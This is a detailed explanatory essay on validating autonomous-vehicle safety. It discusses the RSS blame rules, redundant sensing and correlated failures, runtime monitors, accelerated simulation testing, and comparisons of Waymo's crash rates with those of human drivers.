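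Under the rules, some crashes are the fault of nobody involved. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the one in front swerves at the last moment round a stationary vehicle. If the follower has no room to swerve, it hits the stationary vehicle without having broken a rule, because it was allowed to assume that the car ahead had kept a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. Without that assumption, the follower would have to stay 45 metres back at 30 metres per second, even with brakes that deliver 10 m/s². According to the paper, motorway drivers often leave much less.

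The guarantee also depends on the numbers in the formula. The table shows how the safe gap in the example changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | Safe gap at 30 metres per second |
|---|---|
| Values in the example | 55 metres |
| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 77 metres |
| Rear car's brakes guarantee only 4 m/s² | 79 metres |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 66 metres |
| Front car may stop dead | 111 metres |
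| Instant response, and both cars brake at 8 m/s² | None |

If the rear car keeps 55 metres back and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car may hit it at 24 mph. The rear car could prevent this by assuming harder braking, but a car that allowed for every vehicle ahead to stop instantly would hold up traffic. Someone therefore has to estimate statistically how often drivers brake harder than the chosen limit. But the answer depends mainly on other people's driving, so the data remain useful after a software update.

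Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua seem to accept that a proof about blame is not enough. The proof addresses their 2024 requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk, but their requirement to match the human failure rate still needs evidence about how often the car crashes.

Researchers outside Mobileye have mostly used RSS to assess simulated traffic, and several have found it poorly suited to part of that task. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test scenarios, describes RSS as widely adopted but says its distances are too conservative for finding the point at which a crash becomes unavoidable. It instead uses a limit that assumes instant responses and the hardest possible braking, as in the last row of the table. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check on who was responsible for a simulated conflict.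 Its main check is a model that brakes gradually, as drivers do, instead of switching between safe and unsafe.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects to how RSS assigns responsibility when a vehicle departs from the proper response in a way that benefits someone. For example, a driver might brake less hard than the rules require to give a skidding lorry behind her more room. This objection makes the rules' definition of blame a less convincing stand-in for safety, but it doesn't undermine the theorem.

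### Dividing the sensing target

A car with a proven driving policy can still cause a crash if it fails to see something. The paper sets a target of at most one crash per billion hours from such mistakes, hardware failures and software bugs together. Testing one sensing system to that standard would take as much driving as before, though the tests would use recordings of it.

Their solution is easiest to follow with two subsystems. If each fails independently once in 31,600 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, since 31,600 squared is about a billion. By the 3/p rule, about 95,000 hours without a failure would show that one subsystem meets its target. If the recording cars carry both sets of sensors, the same recordings can test both subsystems, so about a hundred thousand hours of recordings would replace three billion.

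The scheme in the 2017 paper has to account for two kinds of sensing error. A subsystem can miss a danger, or it can report a "ghost", a danger that isn't there, which may make the car brake hard on a motorway for no reason. If a car with two subsystems brakes when either reports danger, misses become very rare but ghosts become twice as frequent, at about one in 16,000 hours. The scheme therefore uses three subsystems and a majority vote.

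Suppose each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p per hour, and any two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake, so the probability that the vote goes wrong is at most 6cp² per hour. If c = 1 and the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, each subsystem can make each kind of mistake once in 77,000 hours.

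The paper's estimate that about 10⁵ examples would be enough to test each subsystem is the right order of magnitude but again lenient. Showing that one subsystem meets its target for one kind of mistake takes 232,000 hours at 95% confidence. Making all six such claims with 95% confidence overall takes about 370,000 hours. RAND's hundred cars could record that much in five months, so this approach would require far less testing if the assumption about c is right.

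The calculation depends so heavily on independence that even choosing an hour as the unit matters. If each failure lasted one second, two independent subsystems would have to fail within a second of each other for the pair to fail. Each could then fail every 750 hours, about once a month of continuous driving, and the pair would still meet the target. Few engineers would trust such a pair, because they would expect something to make both fail at once.

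### When both subsystems fail together

Suppose that 1% of one subsystem's failures also disable the other. If each subsystem fails once in 31,600 hours, the two fail together once in 3.2 million hours, which is roughly how often American drivers kill someone and about 300 times as often as the target allows. In the paper's notation, c is about 316 instead of 1. To meet the target with 1% of failures in common, each subsystem could fail only once in ten million hours, and showing that would take 30 million hours of recordings.

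An engineer could try to show that shared failures are rarer than this. To keep the joint rate within one per billion hours, at most one in 31,600 of a subsystem's failures can be shared. By the rule of three, she would need to observe about 95,000 failures with none shared. At one failure per 31,600 hours, that would take three billion hours, the amount of testing the division was meant to avoid.

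*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reaches the same conclusion by analysing the correlation between failures. If each of two subsystems fails with a small probability p and their failures have correlation r, the probability that both fail is about rp + p². Redundancy therefore gives its full benefit only if r is about as small as p. In the paper's most favourable scenario, using two independent networks reduces the number of labelled images needed for testing from 1.5 trillion to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

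They also measured the correlation for pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters and tiny photographs. Networks with different designs, trained on separate data, had correlations of 0.58 on the letters and 0.65 on the photographs. When one network misread a letter, the other misread it roughly six times in ten, instead of the one in ten expected by chance. Separating the training data lowered the correlation somewhat, but changing the design made almost no difference. Training networks to fail on different images could remove the average correlation but made the individual networks worse. These were toy problems with very high error rates, so the figures are a poor guide to how a car would perform, but they show that developing systems separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

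The classic evidence comes from ordinary programs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

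Twenty-three of the programs were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. One Irvine program failed 97 times, and a Virginia program that failed on only 0.2% of all tests also failed on 94 of those 97. Another Virginia program failed twice in a million tests, both times together with the same Irvine program. But diversity did sometimes work. A different Irvine program failed 260 times, never on a test that any Virginia program also failed.

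The programmers had made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and the longest program had only about 1,000 lines. They claimed that using several programs may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli went further, arguing that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for systems that must almost never fail.

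Mobileye has a better case for independence than Knight and Leveson's students had, because its subsystems use different physics. Radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around irrelevant metal objects, while cameras are affected by bad weather but not by metal objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that aren't there. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* page describes two development vehicles, one driving on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar alone. Such vehicles can show that each subsystem works by itself, but not how often both would fail in the same situation, because the two vehicles are never in the same place at the same time.

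In Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy*, Shashua compares the subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, and asks how likely both are to crash at the same time. Their software probably won't, but both phones will get wet if their owner falls into a river. A car's subsystems could likewise fail together because of an unusual object that both engineering teams left out of their training data, an error in a shared map, or a loss of power. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

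Mobileye says it can test its perception software on data from billions of miles driven by customers' cars with driver assistance. This data provides a great deal of evidence about cameras, but the 2017 paper noted that few cars carried lidar. A recording without lidar cannot show whether the camera and lidar subsystems would have failed together.

### Which software changes leave the proof valid

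The proof applies to any driving policy that obeys the rules. Engineers can retrain the planner, change how it chooses lanes, or make its driving smoother, and the theorem still holds without new test miles as long as the same rules limit every command. Miles driven with an earlier version, however many, cannot give that assurance about the new one.

Other changes do require new work. If an update slows the software so that the car responds in 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5, the safe gap in the example grows by more than four metres, and the guarantee no longer holds for a car that still uses the old gap. Weaker brakes or a heavier load can have the same effect. If engineers change the code that enforces the rules, they must verify it again, and they may need new assumptions if the car moves to a country where people drive differently. After a change to sensing, they must repeat the tests on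 recordings. Mobileye says it can validate updates to each subsystem on tens of thousands of hours of data, but this again assumes that the update has not introduced a new failure that the subsystems share.

The death rate may change even when the theorem still holds. Suppose a new planner brakes sharply more often, always within the rules. More tailgating drivers will run into it, and more people may die, even though those drivers will always be at fault under the rules. Engineers have to observe the new version in traffic to find out. For total deaths, the 2017 paper's argument about software changes therefore still applies to the paper's own solution.

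### A small monitor that engineers can verify

A car can enforce such rules with a runtime monitor, a small program that checks each command from the main driving software and overrides unsafe ones. *Certified Control* proposes such an architecture. Engineers can verify the monitor and leave it unchanged when they retrain the rest of the software, as with the simpler safety systems discussed earlier.

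A monitor also allows a sounder version of the multiplication. An assessor estimates the chance that the monitor contains any relevant fault, rather than how often the monitor and the main software fail together. Whether the monitor has such a fault does not depend on the weather or the traffic, and a monitor without one catches every dangerous command, including those from a new version of the main software. The chance of a dangerous command getting through is then at most the chance that the main software issues one multiplied by the chance that the monitor is faulty.

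Suppose the main software issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the assessor is 99.9% sure that the monitor is faultless. A dangerous command would then get past the monitor at most once in ten million hours, about a third as often as American drivers kill someone. After each update, the company would have to show again that the main software issues dangerous commands no more than once in 10,000 hours. That takes 30,000 hours without a dangerous command, which RAND's hundred cars could drive in under two weeks. To meet Mobileye's original target of once in a billion hours, the assessor would have to be 99.999% sure of the monitor, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence.

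The two probabilities may also not be fully independent. If the engineers misunderstood how cyclists behave, they may have built the same mistake into both the main software and the monitor's specification. The monitor can also check a command only against sensor data, so if both sensing subsystems miss a pedestrian, even a faultless monitor will let the car drive at her.

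## Simulated driving and accelerated tests

A proof that a car will never be to blame for a crash does not show how many crashes it will be in. To find that out for a new version of the software, engineers have to observe it in traffic, which a computer can simulate. In principle, simulation addresses both parts of the 2017 argument. Engineers can simulate billions of miles of driving cheaply and without endangering anyone, and they can repeat those miles after every software change, with simulated road users who react to the new version.

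Simulating enough miles is computationally feasible. Feng, Yan and colleagues simulated 35 million miles of highway driving in about 65 hours on 500 processor cores (*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, 2021). At that speed, 10,000 cores would cover Mobileye's figure of thirty billion miles in about four months, compared with more than 1,100 years for RAND's hundred cars. Software that has to interpret simulated camera images runs more slowly, perhaps by a factor of fifteen. By 2021, Waymo had simulated 15 billion miles in total, half of Mobileye's figure, presumably spread over many software versions.

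### Making rare events common

Almost all of those miles are uneventful, so testers have looked for ways to skip them. In accelerated testing, they make dangerous events happen more often than on real roads, then give each resulting crash less weight to correct for this. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. The estimate is

crash rate per run ≈ (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of simulated runs and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. xᵢ stands for everything the other road users do in that run, P(xᵢ) is the probability that they would do it in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that they do it in the test. The ratio works like the one for reweighting recorded drives, except that the tester changes the behaviour of the other road users and can choose q in advance.

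Suppose the car crashes only when the driver ahead brakes hard and the driver behind is following too closely. In ordinary traffic, each happens independently in one run in 1,000, so the car crashes once in a million runs. A tester who simulated ordinary traffic would need 50 million runs to see about 50 crashes.

Instead, she makes each event happen in one run in ten. They now coincide in one run in 100, so 5,000 runs produce about 50 crashes. Each event is a hundred times as frequent as it should be, so each crash gets a weight of 1/100 × 1/100, or 0.0001. Her estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 5,000, which is one in a million. Its typical chance error is about 14%, the same as from 50 million ordinary runs.

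### How poor sampling ruins the estimate

Suppose the car has a second fault, which the tester hasn't thought of. It fails to brake when a child runs out from behind a parked van, and this also causes a crash once in a million runs. The true crash rate is therefore two in a million. Her 5,000 runs still produce about 50 crashes of the first kind, but have only a 0.5% chance of including the child. She will almost certainly report about half the true rate, with an estimated error of only 14%.

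If the child appears, that crash has a weight slightly above 1, because the tester did nothing to make it more frequent. That one crash raises her estimate to about 250 in a million, more than a hundred times the true rate. Averaged over many such tests, the estimates approach the true rate, so the method is statistically unbiased. But a company that runs the test once will probably get an estimate that is half the true rate.

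A tester can also make the estimate unreliable by altering too many decisions. Feng and colleagues show that the estimate's variance grows exponentially with the number of decisions altered. As with reweighted drives, 100 needless alterations that each increased the variance by 10% would together multiply it by about 14,000, more than cancelling the ten-thousandfold gain in the example.

### The main experiments

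O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used a computer to search for a good way to sample in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated six vehicles on two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California. One was the car under test, and neural networks trained on videos of highway traffic drove the other five. A run counted as dangerous if the time left before a collision fell below a very low limit.

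The search ran a batch of simulations, selected the most dangerous 1%, and made the conditions that produced them more likely in the next batch. It eventually boxed the car in and sped up the vehicles behind it by 20%. Dangerous events then occurred 2 to 20 times as often as in ordinary sampling.

That gain is modest, and the search takes runs too. For a car that relied on lidar, the search used 500,000 runs before the 100,000 that produced the estimate. For the rarest events, 600,000 ordinary runs would have given a more precise estimate. For a car that used cameras, the search was much shorter and saved runs overall. The accelerated estimates were also lower than the ordinary ones in seven of the eight published comparisons, and in two of them by about half or more. These comparisons share runs, so the pattern could be chance, but a sampler that undersamples some kinds of danger would also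 produce it.

In 2021, Feng and colleagues made much larger gains by altering less than 2% of the manoeuvres around the car. They built simulated highway traffic from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Every second, each simulated vehicle changed lanes or took one of 31 rates of acceleration, with the same frequencies as real drivers in similar positions. The program then picked the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and raised the chance of a dangerous move by that vehicle alone. As a safeguard, it let the chosen vehicle behave naturally part of the time. At the recommended setting of half the time, no single alteration can produce a weight above 2.

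The program needs a rough model of the car under test to judge which moves are dangerous. Feng and colleagues suggest building this model from earlier versions' test results. This use of old evidence is attractive because the old results only help choose the tests and do not count towards the new version's safety record. If the new version drives differently, the test becomes less efficient but remains unbiased. But a bad mismatch could bring back the problem of the child behind the van.

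In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues replaced the hand-built rules with a neural network that learned when to make a dangerous move (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Such a network learns almost nothing about crashes from ordinary traffic, so they trained it only on critical moments and discarded more than 99% of the time steps. They also tested a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks. A computer simulated all the surrounding traffic and presented it to the car's software as if it were on the track.

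The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, simulated highway, first driving policy | 44 million | 87,000 | 500 |
| 2021, simulated highway, second driving policy | 141 million | 23,000 | 6,000 |
| 2023, simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
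| 2023, simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| 2023, simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 |
| 2023, real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The speed-ups of more than 100,000 compare the number of tests actually run with a calculated number of ordinary tests, since nobody could put a real car through 25 million tests. A kind of crash that the sampler did not provoke would have had practically no chance of appearing in the 156 tests. This danger affected one of the samplers trained for the 2023 study. It underestimated the crash rate, even though it caused more and more crashes as its training went on and so seemed to be improving.

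The 2023 study also tested a second driving policy with the same trained traffic, without adjusting it, and still got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. For a company that updates its software often, this result may matter more than the previous one, because the company would not necessarily have to train new test traffic for each version.

"Accurate" here means that the result matches the one from ordinary simulated traffic, and Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" in the same way. If real drivers brake hard twice as often as the simulated ones, the tester in the earlier example will report half the true crash rate, however many runs she makes. Accelerated testing therefore saves computing time but can't correct an inaccurate model of human drivers.

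### Newer simulated traffic

The same Michigan group has since checked its simulated drivers against crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, which has six signalled junctions and three roundabouts. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records, and the mix of crash types was similar. The check is independent only if the designers did not also use crash records to tune the simulated drivers.

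The match is also for crashes of all severities combined. By RAND's figure, deaths are about 275 times rarer than these crashes, so a simulator could reproduce the crash rate almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about deaths.

In this traffic, a recent version of Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as human drivers. Only a very bad simulator would produce a difference that large by mistake. If the software had come out 20% safer than human drivers, a small error in the simulated traffic could account for the difference.

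Other researchers want simulated road users to behave more like people in dangerous situations. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which finds records of real crashes that fit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. It is meant to correct a weakness of earlier simulators, whose dangerous drivers often move in ways that people don't, or make dangerous moves too often or too rarely.

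Developers can also train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the car's sensors will receive next, depending on what the car does. In principle, such a network could replace both the artificial scenery and the separate models of other drivers. But it learns people's reactions from recordings, which contain no direct evidence of how people would respond to a manoeuvre that no recorded car has made.

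### The objection from new manoeuvres

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised essentially this problem in 2017 and concluded that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. Suppose engineers run one driving policy in the simulator and on real roads, and the two crash rates agree to within one per billion hours. They then change the policy. Once in a hundred million hours, the new policy does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulated drivers don't react this way, because real drivers never encountered this behavior under the old policy. The simulator can therefore be accurate for the old policy and miss a fault that makes the new one crash at ten times the target rate.

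The engineers could find the mistake by driving the new version on real roads until the reaction occurred. That would take a hundred million hours on average, and simulation was supposed to make such driving unnecessary.

This objection applies to the simulators described above. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their traffic recordings do not show how people interact with autonomous vehicles. In the 2021 highway simulation, vehicles choose their moves independently and complete every lane change within one second, so a car can't edge over to see whether the driver behind will let it in.

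The argument doesn't quite establish its conclusion, though. It shows that a simulator may get one driving policy's crash rate right and another's wrong, but not that engineers can check a simulator only by comparing total crash rates, or that every update introduces an action human drivers have never encountered.

### Checking the simulated drivers in parts

Testers can check for the behaviour that leads to crashes instead of waiting for crashes. Suppose a new software version cuts in tightly once in 1,000 hours of driving. If the driver behind is distracted in one such case in 100, and a distracted driver brakes too late one time in 100, the car causes a crash once in ten million hours.

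Engineers can count the tight cut-ins by running the new version in simulation. The other two figures describe people, so they should remain valid when the software changes. Researchers could measure each to within 20% from about 10,000 suitable observations, far less data than the ten million hours it takes to see one crash.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one applies to the situation the previous steps have created. If distracted drivers also tend to follow too closely, they will brake too late more than one time in 100. The same error can occur with redundant sensors, when failures that seem independent have a common cause.

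Published checks have covered some of the steps. Feng and colleagues compared 20,000 kilometres of their 2021 simulated traffic with recordings of real traffic and found very similar speeds and gaps between vehicles. Two standard traffic models produced much less natural patterns, even though researchers had fitted them to drivers in Virginia and Shanghai. But a model can reproduce everyday speeds and gaps and still be wrong about what people do in the last second before a crash.

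This kind of checking works best for updates that change how often a car makes familiar manoeuvres. Some errors cancel out when engineers compare two versions in the same simulator. If the simulated drivers are distracted half as often as real ones, both versions will seem too safe, but the simulator may still rank them correctly. Nobody can measure in advance how people will react to a manoeuvre they have never seen, so the 2017 objection still applies to those updates.

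### Correcting the simulator with real runs

Another reply is to measure the simulator's error and subtract it. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with paired runs, in which the same software meets the same situation on the road and in the simulator. They combine the n pairs with k further situations that they run only in simulation:

estimate = F + β(G′ − G)

Here F is the average real result in the paired runs, G is the average simulated result in those runs, and G′ is the average in the extra simulated runs. If the extra situations are harder than the paired ones, the formula adjusts the real average to account for the difference. The factor β depends on how well simulated results predict real ones. A simulator that is consistently too optimistic does not bias the estimate, because its error appears in both G and G′ and cancels.

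With the best choice of β, the variance is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where Var(F) is the variance of a single real result and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A useless simulator, with a correlation of zero, leaves the tester no worse off than with the real runs alone. With a correlation of 0.9 and plenty of simulation, she needs only about a fifth as many real runs. In experiments on driving and on a four-legged robot, the method consistently made the estimates more precise than real runs alone did.

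*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a closely related method to robots, also using a few paired trials to correct many simulated ones.

For deaths, the method would save far too few miles. RAND estimates that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 11 billion miles. If the same reduction applied, a correlation of 0.9 would cut that to about 2 billion, and reaching 11 million would require a correlation of about 0.9995. The tester also could not measure the correlation for deaths until some had happened in the paired runs. Luo and colleagues say their method estimates average performance, and they treat measuring rare extremes as a separate task.

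Luo and colleagues point out that logs from an earlier driving policy can take the place of the simulator in this method. If the old and new versions perform similarly in the same situations, the old results reduce the number of new runs needed. The size of that reduction is determined from the data, so an assessor doesn't have to state how confident she is that the update did no harm. The method still requires real runs with the new version, and those runs will probably miss a very rare fault introduced by the update.

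### Using simulation to find faults

The task is much easier if engineers use simulation only to find faults. A simulated crash can expose a programming error even if nobody knows how often the situation arises. Engineers can reproduce the crash, correct the software, and run the same situation again with every later version. O'Kelly and colleagues similarly say that their method can still find dangerous situations when the traffic model is inaccurate.

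Liu and colleagues found such a fault in Autoware, which could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. They told its developers, who fixed it. Finding and fixing the fault did not depend on whether the estimate of one crash in 330 miles was right.

A simulator that stops finding faults gives weaker evidence, because the car may be safe or the simulator may be unable to produce the situations in which the car fails. In the 2017 example, no number of runs would show that the odd manoeuvre was dangerous if the simulated drivers always reacted to it calmly. Engineers can also waste effort on simulated crashes that no real driver would cause, and may make the car too timid as a result. Developers still rely on simulation, usually alongside other evidence, when they decide whether to release an update.

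### Testing against a list of scenarios

A tester can put the car through a list of scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road, instead of simulating whole journeys. Carmakers have long used such fixed tests. O'Kelly and colleagues credit them with helping in the design of airbags and seat belts, but expect them to be less effective for complex driving software.

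Liu and colleagues' assessment included 14 driving skills, most of them tested in 33 to 99 variations. Autoware passed six. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit pedestrians 79% of the time when they crossed elsewhere. A failure like that is enough to show that the car isn't ready, even without a crash rate.

A passed test is harder to interpret than a failed one. Autoware avoided a collision in all 50 crosswalk cases. If these were a random sample of crosswalk encounters, the result would give 95% confidence only that Autoware fails in fewer than 6% of them. The testers deliberately included many difficult cases, so its failure rate in ordinary encounters may be much lower, but these cases alone aren't enough to tell how low.

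Lists also leave out some crashes. The crash types in this one account for 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county, and each type can happen in endless ways. Adding unusual hazards may not help much. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

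Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also worried that developers would tune their software to pass the list, as a learner driver might practise only the examiner's usual route. Some newer proposals make this more likely. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a system that both tests and trains a driving policy in simulation, adding the situations in which it fails to a library for reuse. This may well produce a better driver, but a good score on the same library afterwards partly reflects training on those situations.

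An outside tester could keep the scenarios secret, but frequent updates would gradually make the secrecy less effective, even if the developer never saw the list. If a company submits a new version every week and keeps only changes that raise its score, after a year it will have fitted its software to the hidden scenarios. The tester would have to keep replacing them, and the scores of successive versions would then no longer be strictly comparable.

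## What deployed fleets have shown

A fleet on public roads meets real drivers, so its crash record does not depend on a model of how people behave. The largest such record belongs to Waymo, which runs a taxi service with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million "rider-only" miles through June 2026, meaning miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle, whether or not there was a rider. At 30 miles per hour, that is about 9 million hours. RAND's formula requires almost exactly that much driving, without a single death, to show that a fleet matches human drivers on deaths. Waymo (2026) announced the figures in September, and they were still its latest in late November.

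Waymo publishes the rates in the table below and the percentage reductions, and the numbers of crashes can be calculated from them. All rates are per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
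| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Waymo uses the Poisson distribution to calculate 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates. A count of three serious crashes is consistent with any true average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Chance has much less effect on the larger count of 183 injury crashes, and the range for that reduction is 79% to 85%. These intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark, which could be larger.

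### The human benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance, Waymo uses police crash reports and mileage data from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city.

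The rates count vehicles involved in crashes, not crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so this mistake would nearly double a robotaxi's apparent risk.

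Waymo also has to allow for crashes that people never report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human rate for injury crashes by 0.68. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags. If people fail to report some of those crashes too, the comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are.

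Each crash is classified by its worst injury, regardless of who was hurt or who was at fault. In July 2026, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and ran into a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, so the crash should count as a serious one for Waymo, even though the car hit her before it reached the Waymo. The human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

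The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways, so it gives no information about how the cars behave in fast traffic.

### A check by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing trivial crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding missing ones to the human total.

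NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 the requirement covered even slight contact. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They excluded incidents on private land, incidents that were not crashes, and those in which a human was driving. Of the remaining 736 crashes, 159 met this standard, including doubtful cases. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of those.

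Those cars had driven about 50 million miles. They had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval, 60% to 75%). For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. That agreement is reassuring because the two methods correct for underreporting differently and would probably not be wrong by the same amount. But both depend on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes.

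The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%). The Austin figure is based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles, which is consistent with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. That is too few crashes to show whether the cars do better or worse there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

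The difference in San Francisco is harder to explain. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the institute reports a 35% reduction. Part of the gap exists because the institute's figure includes crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, its rates give a reduction of 76%. Most of the rest probably comes from the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 after adjusting for unreported crashes and for the dense streets where its cars drive. The institute's benchmark seems too strict for a taxi that spends much of its time downtown. The accuracy of Waymo's depends on how well its model describes differences in risk between neighbourhoods.

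### Objections and Waymo's answers

One objection to Waymo's safety results is that the company produced them itself. Waymo answers that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and that journals have reviewed its methods. Understanding AI, a newsletter, tried another check by reading the federal reports on the 45 most serious Waymo crashes between February and August 2025. Of the 41 that involved a driving mistake, its author judged 37 to be mostly or wholly other people's fault. In 24 crashes the Waymo was not moving. The doubtful cases included three in which another vehicle scraped past a robotaxi in a tight space, and one in which a Waymo braked for a cat and several cars behind it ran into one another. Waymo wrote the reports, so a reader can judge only what the company chose to describe.

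Robotaxis also travel empty for part of the day, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in police-reportable crashes were empty. Crashes caused only property damage for 81% of the empty cars and 55% of the occupied ones. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. Since the airbag rate is down by the same 82%, empty seats can't account for most of the improvement.

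Teoh and colleagues also argue, as Mobileye does, that a car can beat the human average and still not be safe, because that average includes bad drivers. Waymo replies that it set out to measure the effect on current road safety. Comparing its crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers would require their mileage, which nobody records. In simulation, Waymo does compare its cars with a model of such a driver.

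Some differences between Waymo's cars and the human benchmark remain. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of those involving human drivers. Without mileage for each speed limit, researchers cannot tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower roads. Night driving may bias the comparison against Waymo. About 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which suggests that its cars do more of their driving in the dark, when driving is more dangerous. Waymo doesn't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages.

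A crash rate also leaves out harm that involves no collision, such as the delay when a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance. Waymo's cars can request advice from a remote worker when the software has trouble with a situation, so the fleet's record reflects the workers' help as well as the software.

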